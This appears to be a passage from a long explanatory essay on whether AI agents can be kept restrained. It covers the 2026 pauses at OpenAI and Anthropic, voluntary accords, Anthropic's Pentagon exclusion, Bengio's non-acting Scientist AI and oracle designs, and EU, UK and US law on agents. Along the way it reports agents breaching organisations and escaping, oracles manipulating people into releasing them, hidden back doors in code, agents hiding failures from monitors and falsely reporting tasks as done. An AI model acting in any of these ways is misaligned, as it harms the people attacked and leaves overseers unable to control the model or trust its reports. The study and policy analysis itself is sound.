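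Anthropic did pause some work a few months later. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The breaches can explain these pauses, but the old pledge cannot, because Anthropic had already dropped it. Both the old policy and the new one seem to have mattered less than what the models did.

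### Promises to slow down together

A company that will hold back only if its rivals do has a reason to seek an agreement. Rai reports that in September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September, proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

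Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither promise by itself slows AI development. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

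The evaluators could still help by raising *p*. A company deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether its rival is doing so, and OpenAI's unannounced restart shows how little an outsider can see. An evaluator working inside OpenAI would have known about it on 1 October. But trust would grow only if evaluators could publish their findings and check that the company had fixed the problems. METR and Redwood could report weaknesses at OpenAI but still had not verified that the company had fixed them.

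On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

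None of these reported commitments limits what a company's AI systems may do without human approval. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules for agents even if those rules allow almost anything. The accord is also voluntary, unlike the order checks that brokers must run, so a company that honours it can lose customers to one that does not sign, or that signs and does little.

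### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did insist on a limit to autonomy in one case. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in later negotiations it wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the talks failed.

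On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain. He relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the outcomes:

| Court and date | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California, 27 August | A military procurement law aimed at risks from an "adversary" | For Anthropic, with a permanent injunction |
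| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C., 25 September | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" | For the government, by two votes to one |

The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The appeals court's majority disagreed about the motive, concluding that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

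The appeals court's reasoning affects any supplier that wants to keep people in charge of a weapon. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the government could now use this exclusion power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

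By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the exclusion remained in force. Contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products from their military work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The military's concern has some merit, because an army cannot easily plan around a component that may stop working if its maker disapproves of the mission. But the same argument would apply to any limit a supplier can enforce, including one that keeps a person in the loop.

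The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, about 0.3 per cent of annual revenue that, according to Reuters, was running above $65 billion by the end of July. The exclusion could be much more expensive because it also applies to other companies' work for the Pentagon. In the two-company game, the exclusion adds a penalty for holding back. If the penalty is 1, a company that holds back gets a payoff of 2 against a passive rival and −1 against an active one. Acting is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, as long as *c* is below 2, whereas without the penalty *c* had to be below 1.

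Anthropic kept to its terms despite the consequences, so a supplier can refuse. But its refusal does not ensure that a human makes the decisions in any weapon, because the Pentagon, which is the owner here, can look for another supplier or build its own AI. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude makes sense only if it expects to manage without it. This is the pattern Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted for armies, though the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" does not prove that it planned to use Claude in a fully autonomous weapon.

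### What the pauses cost and why they happened

The pauses varied a good deal in scope and length.

| Start | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI's training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days |
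| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | At least until 18 November |

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days. If both had stopped the same work, it would have lost about a third of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. That is a real sacrifice in an industry where a model can be out of date within months, though 25 days is about 7 per cent of a year. OpenAI claims the pauses came at "great cost", but no public figure shows how much money it lost.

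Accidents best explain the timing of the pauses. OpenAI stopped work right after it discovered the July attack and again within days of the September escape. It gave the accidents and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons. Pressure from staff may also have contributed, though a company has little reason to disclose it.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from the accidents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Kahn reports that some of the attacks had affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Each of those organisations might have a claim against the company, and officials were asking for stronger oversight. A short pause would harm OpenAI less than a harsh new law. These motives would all raise OpenAI's estimate of *c*, as would a sincere concern for safety, so its behaviour doesn't show how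 much each one mattered.

Competition was a reason not to pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, telling reporters in August of an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He expected others to build such systems whatever his company did. OpenAI still paused without waiting for an agreement, which in the game makes sense only if it thought the danger was above 2.5 or trusted its rivals not to take advantage. A short pause also does a company less harm than it would in the game, because not all of its customers would leave within 11 days.

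### Restraint, or only alarm

An optimist can point out that AI companies evidently can restrain their systems and sometimes do, although Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument implies that they rarely would. OpenAI gave up weeks of training while racing its competitors, and cancelled a launch on the eve of its biggest developer event. It still trains its best models without live internet access. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts to defend a limit on autonomous weapons.

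A pessimist would point out that OpenAI ended each pause as soon as it believed it had repaired the latest fault. The first repair failed within about a month of its announcement, and the second pause was no longer than the first. The continuing ban on live internet access is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, since OpenAI says that neither training nor most testing requires such access.

The pessimist's account fits the dates better. Yet airlines also stop when something goes wrong and restart after a repair, and few people call that weakness. This works for airlines because a fault usually causes small incidents before a large one, and because the rest of the industry survives a crash and can learn from it. A company that waits for visible danger before pausing has no protection against an AI system whose first serious failure is also its worst, or one that hides its failures from the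 monitors.

A better test would be a long pause with no recent accident to explain it, while rivals kept releasing improved agents. None of the 2026 pauses meets that description. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but OpenAI was selling other agents while it withheld that one. After the summer's accidents, neither company turned its agents back into systems that only answer questions. OpenAI restricted where its agents could practise and built an imitation of the web so they could continue. If any developer ever keeps a very capable system passive, it will probably be one that never set out to build an agent.

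## Scientist AI: a system designed not to act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, wants to build a highly intelligent AI that never tries to achieve anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI, because it would explain the world and make predictions, as an idealised scientist does, without trying to change anything. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. LawZero is funded by donations and has no customers demanding agents, so it has a better chance than most owners of keeping an oracle passive.

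### Theories and probabilities

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only calculate probabilities.

The system has two parts. The first, a world model, produces theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and gives each theory a weight. A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over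 all the theories.

Suppose a greenhouse owner's tomato plants have wilted even though the sprinklers ran yesterday. The owner asks whether the plants will die if they get more water today. Dry soil would explain the wilting, but so would rotting roots, which more water would make worse. Say the root-rot theory takes one more bit to state, so it starts with half the weight of the dry-soil theory. But it explains much better why the plants wilted after watering, so its relative weight increases.

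| Theory | Starting weight | Chance of wilting after watering | Weight given the evidence | Chance that more water kills the plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 2/3 | 20% | 1/3 | 6% |
| Rotting roots | 1/3 | 80% | 2/3 | 60% |

The weights in the fourth column are the products of the second and third columns, rescaled to add up to 1. The system's answer is 1/3 × 6% + 2/3 × 60%, or 42%. Bengio and colleagues warn that an ordinary neural network may rely on a single explanation when several fit. If it relied on the dry-soil explanation, it would put the danger at 6%, and the owner would turn on the sprinklers.

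Nobody can list every possible theory about the world, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve as the network gets more computation. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only in narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to handle.

### Removing the system's motives

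A language model learns by imitating text that people wrote, and may pick up their goals along with their knowledge. Scientist AI would instead treat the text as evidence about the writer. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who says "I agree with you" in an interview. The system would record as fact only that the applicant said this, and then estimate whether the applicant really agrees or just wants the job. Bengio compares today's models to actors, who imitate and please, and Scientist AI to a psychologist.

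Training would reward the system only for explaining a fixed collection of data, never for what happens after it answers. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer and the system could not pursue a plan across conversations.

A remaining problem is that a forecast can change what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, showed this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their setup, once investors and customers see a forecast, a company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have earned 6, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 comes true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore do best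 to choose a forecast that people will then fulfil. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that a far more capable oracle could choose an answer that gets people to release it.

Their "counterfactual oracle" gets no reward for answers that people read. Occasionally, at random, an answer goes only to an automatic system, which later checks it against the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* measures accuracy and *I* is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people saw it. The oracle does best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

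Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can only choose from a list of answers that its makers consider safe. A 5-bit oracle has 32 possible answers, perhaps too few for a manipulative message. If two such oracles each supplied half of a longer answer, they could together pick any of 1,024 messages, so people must check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

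*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so people still see every answer. Bengio and colleagues similarly ask Scientist AI for the probability of an event in a world where its output affects nothing.

These designs address the system's motives but not its owner's. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a low-bandwidth oracle picks the share that will do best over the next week. It can hardly manipulate anyone by naming a company, but its owner can write a program that buys whichever share it names. The owner of a counterfactual oracle even has a reason to remove the safeguard, because a firm that publishes forecasts would rather be right about the 7.8 than about the 6.

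### Two of the three uses involve agents

The first use Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI is research. It would suggest the experiments most likely to show which theory is right, and people would carry them out and add the results to the data. In the greenhouse, it would suggest digging up one plant to see whether the roots are rotting, because another photograph of the leaves wouldn't show that. This partly answers Gwern's argument that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system can choose an experiment without performing it.

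The system could also serve as a guardrail for an agent. When the agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch (*AI Safety*, 2026), Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks it if the probability is above a threshold. Safety rules are often ambiguous, so the guardrail would consider several readings of a rule and could reject an action that is dangerous under even one plausible reading. Bengio argues that the guardrail does not have to be an agent, since it only has to predict consequences, and that it should not be a system that might lie. It must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

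The third use is to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. Bengio and colleagues would trust Scientist AI with this question more than they would trust an agent, because an agent might propose code with a hidden back door. They suggest that humanity may need a safe agent to defend itself against a rogue one, which they think could arise if, for example, hostile people converted a non-agentic AI into an agent.

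Of the three uses, only research leaves every action to people. A guardrail is useful only if there is an agent to guard, and the third use is a step towards building one. Bengio and colleagues say that a good starting point for safer general agents would be a Scientist AI "turned into an agent", with its guardrails attached. A reliable guardrail would also strengthen the owner's case for letting an AI act. Anthropic, for example, stopped asking most users to approve each command once it had an automatic checker that caught more dangerous commands than people did.

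### Who sets the threshold

With a threshold of 10 per cent, the guardrail would stop an agent from watering the tomatoes, because the estimated risk is 42 per cent. But suppose the plants have a 35 per cent chance of dying if nobody does anything, and a 20 per cent chance if the agent drains the soil. The guardrail would also block draining, even though doing nothing is riskier for the plants.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a different test that avoids this result. It compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, and blocks the action if

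log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) > α

where *p* is the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, *q* is the probability if it does not, and α is the threshold. Draining now passes easily because it lowers the risk. Watering scores about 0.30. An action that raises a risk from 1 to 2 per cent scores about 0.70. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would therefore allow watering, which adds seven deaths per hundred plants, and block the other action, which adds one death per hundred. The test is strict where the world is safe and more permissive where things are already going badly. Somebody who is losing a war, like the desperate owner that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, could get more dangerous actions past it than somebody at peace.

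A test applied to one action at a time can also miss risk that builds up over many actions. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, each would pass a test that blocks only actions with a risk above 1 per cent. But an agent that takes 1,000 such actions has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once, assuming the risks are independent. The guardrail would therefore have to assess whole plans as well as single actions.

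Whoever runs the guardrail also chooses the risk threshold. Suppose an action earns a firm $1,000, but an accident would cost the firm $10,000 and other people $990,000. The firm gains on average if the risk of an accident is below 10 per cent, but the risk would have to be below 0.1 per cent for the action to be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. The firm could therefore set the threshold 100 times too high even if the predictor gave it the right probability.

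### How an owner could make it act

The greenhouse owner might get tired of asking questions and write a short program to query the AI instead. The program queries how likely the plants are to survive if it waters them, drains the soil or does nothing, and gets 58, 80 and 65 per cent. It opens the drain, and an hour later it adds the latest sensor readings to the query and sends it again.

Scientist AI itself still has no goal, no memory and no way to open a valve. The owner's program supplies all three, with a line of code that selects the option with the highest chance of survival, a file of past readings, and a connection to the pipes. Scientist AI and the program together form an agent in the ordinary sense of the word.

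Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent, on purpose or inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, having other software do it, and feeding back the results. They also concede that asking for plans of action could bring back the dangers of agents, even though nobody rewarded the system for reaching a goal. The plan most likely to succeed might include gaining power or getting around a safety rule.

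The proposed technical safeguard is a second Scientist AI that examines each question and answer and blocks the risky ones. This could stop a customer who reaches the system through its developer's servers, but not the owner, who can switch the check off. Bengio made a similar point in his talk when he said that if anyone can download a model, a user can delete the lines of code that contain the safety conditions.

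Bengio and colleagues attribute deliberately converting such a system into an agent to "bad actors" with military or economic purposes. This is too narrow, since a grower who automates a greenhouse is not a bad actor, and neither were the trading firms that let their programs place orders. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that competition between companies and between countries favours AI systems with more autonomy.

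They therefore call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties alongside the technical work, though they say even these would not remove the risk, only reduce it. They also hope the design would make such rules easier to agree on. A government that expects to miss out on new medicines by restricting agents will hesitate to do so, but it may be more willing if a system that only answers questions could supply most of them.

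### LawZero's work in 2025 and 2026

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, though TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put the figure at $30 million and the team at just over a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that by January 2026 LawZero had recruited prominent people to its board and advisory council, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio said then that most leading AI companies were still betting on agents, for quick profits and lower costs.

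LawZero's main publication of 2026 is the July paper that contains the new guardrail test, and its central result is a piece of mathematics. Training could produce any of a vast number of predictors, some of them dangerous. The paper groups predictors by how well they meet the training objective and proves, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

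The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. If a predictor underestimated danger on one question in ten, and a harmful plan needed 20 such mistakes, the chance of making all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰, provided the mistakes were unrelated. Training could make them related, which is why *C* matters. The paper argues that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. This argument is plausible, but the paper measures neither number. It also relies on software that turns ordinary text into statements about who claimed what, and it gives only the requirements for that software, not a finished method.

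The proof's omissions matter more for the owner's temptation. It does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, or the safety of agents that somebody builds on top of one. The paper's guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and the design now has a place for action as well. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes separate code, which people can audit, that would handle tasks such as searching and using tools, behind a guardrail. The complete system could therefore act, even though the predictor inside it would remain an oracle.

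On 27 July LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). So about 17 months after the original proposal, LawZero still expected to do much of that work.

A reader who commented on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted the distinction between a system that acts and one that doesn't. The reader argued that a program could easily be trained to classify chess moves by quality, and that it becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". The reader added that a powerful system would probably form theories about itself, and that several world models might fit the data equally well, so a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. The reader liked the direction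 of the research but saw no real assurance of safety in it.

A reply under the same summary treats agency as a matter of degree. It argues that training a system for years on a company's share price, with many actions a second, would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, while training one on the quality of its answers, regardless of their effects, is much less likely to. This reasonably supports the claim that Scientist AI would not become an agent by itself, but it does not answer the chess example, in which a person turns the system into an agent by using its output differently.

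### What a design can change

Converting Scientist AI into an agent would be more awkward than difficult. The owner's program would have to ask about each possible action separately, so a task with ten steps and five options at each step would take 50 questions. The system would also have had no practice at acting, and such practice seems to have helped OpenAI's agents. A trading firm would probably buy a faster agent from somebody else. In that case, Scientist AI would stay passive because the people most tempted to convert it don't use it, and the agents they use instead would go on acting.

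The design has a better chance where most of the value lies in the system's answers. Suppose a drug company could earn $100 million with an autonomous research agent and $95 million with Scientist AI and a staff of chemists. Letting the system act would earn the company only $5 million more, and a modest fear of accidents or lawsuits would outweigh that. But a firm that wants to replace its customer service staff would get much less value from an oracle than from an agent. Bengio said in his talk that replacing workers requires agency and long-term planning, and that this creates a huge commercial incentive.

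Converting a Scientist AI into an agent might also do less damage. If LawZero's argument is right, the converted system would pursue the goal its owner gave it and have no hidden goals of its own. That would remove one of the main reasons to fear advanced agents, but a badly chosen goal or a malicious owner would still be dangerous.

LawZero can decline to turn its own system into an agent, and that may be enough for a time. But Bengio's plan needs a government, a donor or an AI company to pay for the full-scale version, and a company that pays for it will still face the same competitors. Unless the funding terms or the law forbid it, that company could add the program that lets the system act whenever keeping it passive became too great a disadvantage.

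## Laws in force: what the EU, the UK and US states require of AI agents

A law can reserve certain decisions for people, as US law does for most prescriptions. It can let a machine decide if certain conditions are met, such as the automatic checks that brokers run on every order. Or it can leave the choice to the owner and hold the owner responsible for the results. The EU's AI Act, which covers every industry, mostly sets conditions, while UK regulators have mostly relied on holding owners responsible. Neither forbids owners from turning an oracle into an agent.

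### What the EU requires of agents

The EU's AI Act has no legal category for agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), legislators kept the definition neutral so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever AI designs changed. Agents meet the definition, and so do oracles, because recommendations count as outputs. Turning an oracle into an agent doesn't by itself move it into a different legal class.

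Duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applications is "high-risk" and has to meet the Act's most demanding requirements. An agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. The recruitment software would still be high-risk if it only ranked candidates for a human manager, so keeping it as an oracle would do little to reduce its owner's duties. In the US, by contrast, medical software can escape regulation by only giving advice.

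Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much. Under Article 26, a firm that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if the firm has reason to think the system poses a risk.

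Article 14 mostly puts people on the loop. On its own, it would let a recruitment agent reject 500 applicants overnight without anyone approving any of the rejections, provided somebody could monitor the agent and intervene. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

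The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to limiting autonomy. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually demand that a human reconsider. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. So even if a system formally only gives advice, its output can count as a decision when people approve it without real scrutiny.

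Article 14 is not yet binding. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and lending were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives firms 16 more months to build agents into hiring and lending before Article 14 applies. Some may depend on those agents by then, which would make a strict reading of the article harder to enforce.

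They also have little official advice on how to oversee an agent. By early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, and its help desk described its thinking about them as "only preliminary". Most of the technical standards that would turn the duties into testable requirements were still drafts.

Nannini and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour changes untraceably through memory and feedback as it works. For example, a recruitment agent might pass its tests in January and by June have learned from managers' reactions to favour applicants from a few well-known employers. The Act treats a "substantial modification" of a system differently from a change its developer planned for. But nobody altered this agent's software, and the firm may be unable to trace when or why its behaviour shifted. ESMA had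 the same worry about small recalibrations of trading algorithms.

If they are right, the Act will keep such agents out of hiring and lending from December 2027, even though it does not ban autonomy. A developer could still comply by freezing the agent's memory or recording every change to it, so the rule would restrict how owners build agents more than how much they delegate to them.

### Duties of the companies that build the models

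The company that sells an agent often didn't train the model inside it. EU law regulates models separately from agents, and its rules for the most capable models apply whether or not anybody has built an agent on them. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs) or designated by the European Commission. Their developers must test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, guard against misuse and report serious incidents.

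Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum would be €1.8 billion. That is a serious threat, but a developer faces it for neglecting a risk or withholding information, not for releasing an agent.

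California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires less of the same companies. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. They must also report certain incidents to the state, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Unlike the White House Accord, the law is binding, but it lets the company decide how much autonomy to give a model. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

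A Florida proposal would have barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying a claim. It was part of a wider AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, which passed the state Senate 35 to 2 in March 2026 but failed in the House, according to RedState's *Nightmare Scenario* (2026).

### Muse arrives in Britain

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, so its regulators apply older laws to agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection; and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. *Agentic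 AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) summarises the regulators' position that organisations deploying agents remain responsible for complying with the law.

Muse, a personal agent from Meta, tested this position. Meta launched it in the United States in September, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late November. Muse can shop, book travel, chase refunds and renew car insurance. According to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, Meta says that Muse cannot make a purchase or send an e-mail without the user's approval, and that a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted.

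On 16 November, eight days before the British launch, the four regulators wrote to ministers about personal agents and what they expected of the firms selling them (DRCF, 2026). They wanted firms to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later changes against those requirements. They also complained in the letter that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

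The FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, complained that Meta had declined to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial environment, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). Such tests normally take weeks or months to arrange, and Payne said Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta said it had engaged constructively.

Muse went on sale in Britain on 24 November with some changes and commitments:

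| Regulator | Main concern | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Fair treatment of consumers | Meta changed its terms, which now require it to provide Muse with "reasonable skill and care" |
| ICO | Users' control of their personal data | Meta joined a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme |
| FCA | Payments and financial advice | Muse could not read bank accounts or give personalised financial guidance |

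The regulators' statements that day left room for further action. CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to personal agents as it does to any other product, and ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) held Meta responsible for ensuring that Muse fully complies with data protection law. Meta had reason to listen, because the CMA can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026).

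Financial regulation had the clearest effect on what Muse could do. The FCA warned companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them if their products include regulated services. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks, but only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. American users already had this feature. The legal requirement held Meta back, at least for a time, without an accident prompting it.

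Financial law regulates advice as well as transactions, so in Muse's case it restricted answering more than acting. British users can have Muse buy them a washing machine, but it can't use their bank statements to tell them whether they can afford one.

None of these reported commitments obliges Meta to keep asking users to approve purchases, but Meta has its own reasons to do so for now. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that, in surveys cited by the DRCF, 66 per cent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 per cent trusted it to place an order, and 60 per cent would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Asking for approval may also protect Meta, because a user who taps "yes" on the wrong order will find it harder to argue that Muse made the mistake, even if the user had stopped reading the requests, as most testers in Anthropic's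 experiment did.

A few days earlier, another agent had bought nine small pizzas in an FCA sandbox trial under stricter terms. Its mandate, agreed with Lloyds Bank, capped its spending per transaction and per month, and it never received the account's security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such cap built in. Like the order limits in automated trading, a spending cap bounds the damage even when nobody reads the approval requests.

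### When an update changes the legal position

Developers usually add abilities to an agent one update at a time, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains how each update can change the provider's legal duties even if the product's general purpose stays the same. For example, if an assistant that helps people understand their household spending is updated to recommend loans or help with applications, its provider may have become a credit broker and need the FCA's authorisation. The FCA looks at what the agent does, so the provider cannot rely on the assessment it made when the product only explained spending.

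Giving an agent access to new information can have the same effect as letting it take a new action. If an agent is given access to a user's inbox, it starts to process the personal data of everyone who has written to that user, including people who have never heard of the product. The provider then needs a lawful basis for processing their data too, and a way to tell them about it.

Taking a person out of the loop can also alter the legal analysis. Legal 500 therefore advises firms that use another company's agent to cover such changes in the contract. A shop might be happy for an agent to check an order's status but want to assess separately whether it may request refunds. Its contract could require the supplier to give notice and get approval before adding the refund feature or removing a confirmation step. Without such a clause, a general right to update the service could let the supplier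 turn a tool that answers questions into one that acts, without the shop's approval.

This is useful because it forces somebody to examine a conversion that might otherwise happen unnoticed, but it is a weak safeguard because whoever does the fresh assessment may conclude that the new action is lawful.

### Responsibility without knowledge or control

Holding the user of an agent responsible works only if the user can do something about the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded study from Queen Mary University of London, argues that users often can't. Regulation assumes that a firm can foresee the dangers of its activities, control them, and explain afterwards what went wrong. With an agent, the firm sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, which may be ones nobody foresaw. The agent may also give a plausible but false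 account of its reasoning.

Companies along an AI agent's supply chain know different things about its risks. Suppose a bank buys an agent to handle complaints. The developer knows from its tests that the model sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't. A second company, which adapted the model for banks and connected it to the refund system, never heard about those tests. The bank is legally responsible, but it learns of the problem only when customers complain that their refunds haven't arrived.

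Reed and colleagues also find that the law can discourage firms from looking for problems. A bank that monitors its agent closely may discover that the agent treats some customers unfairly. The bank then has to intervene, and its records could be used as evidence that it breached financial, data protection and AI rules all at once. If it had monitored the agent less, it could more plausibly claim that it didn't know about the unfair treatment.

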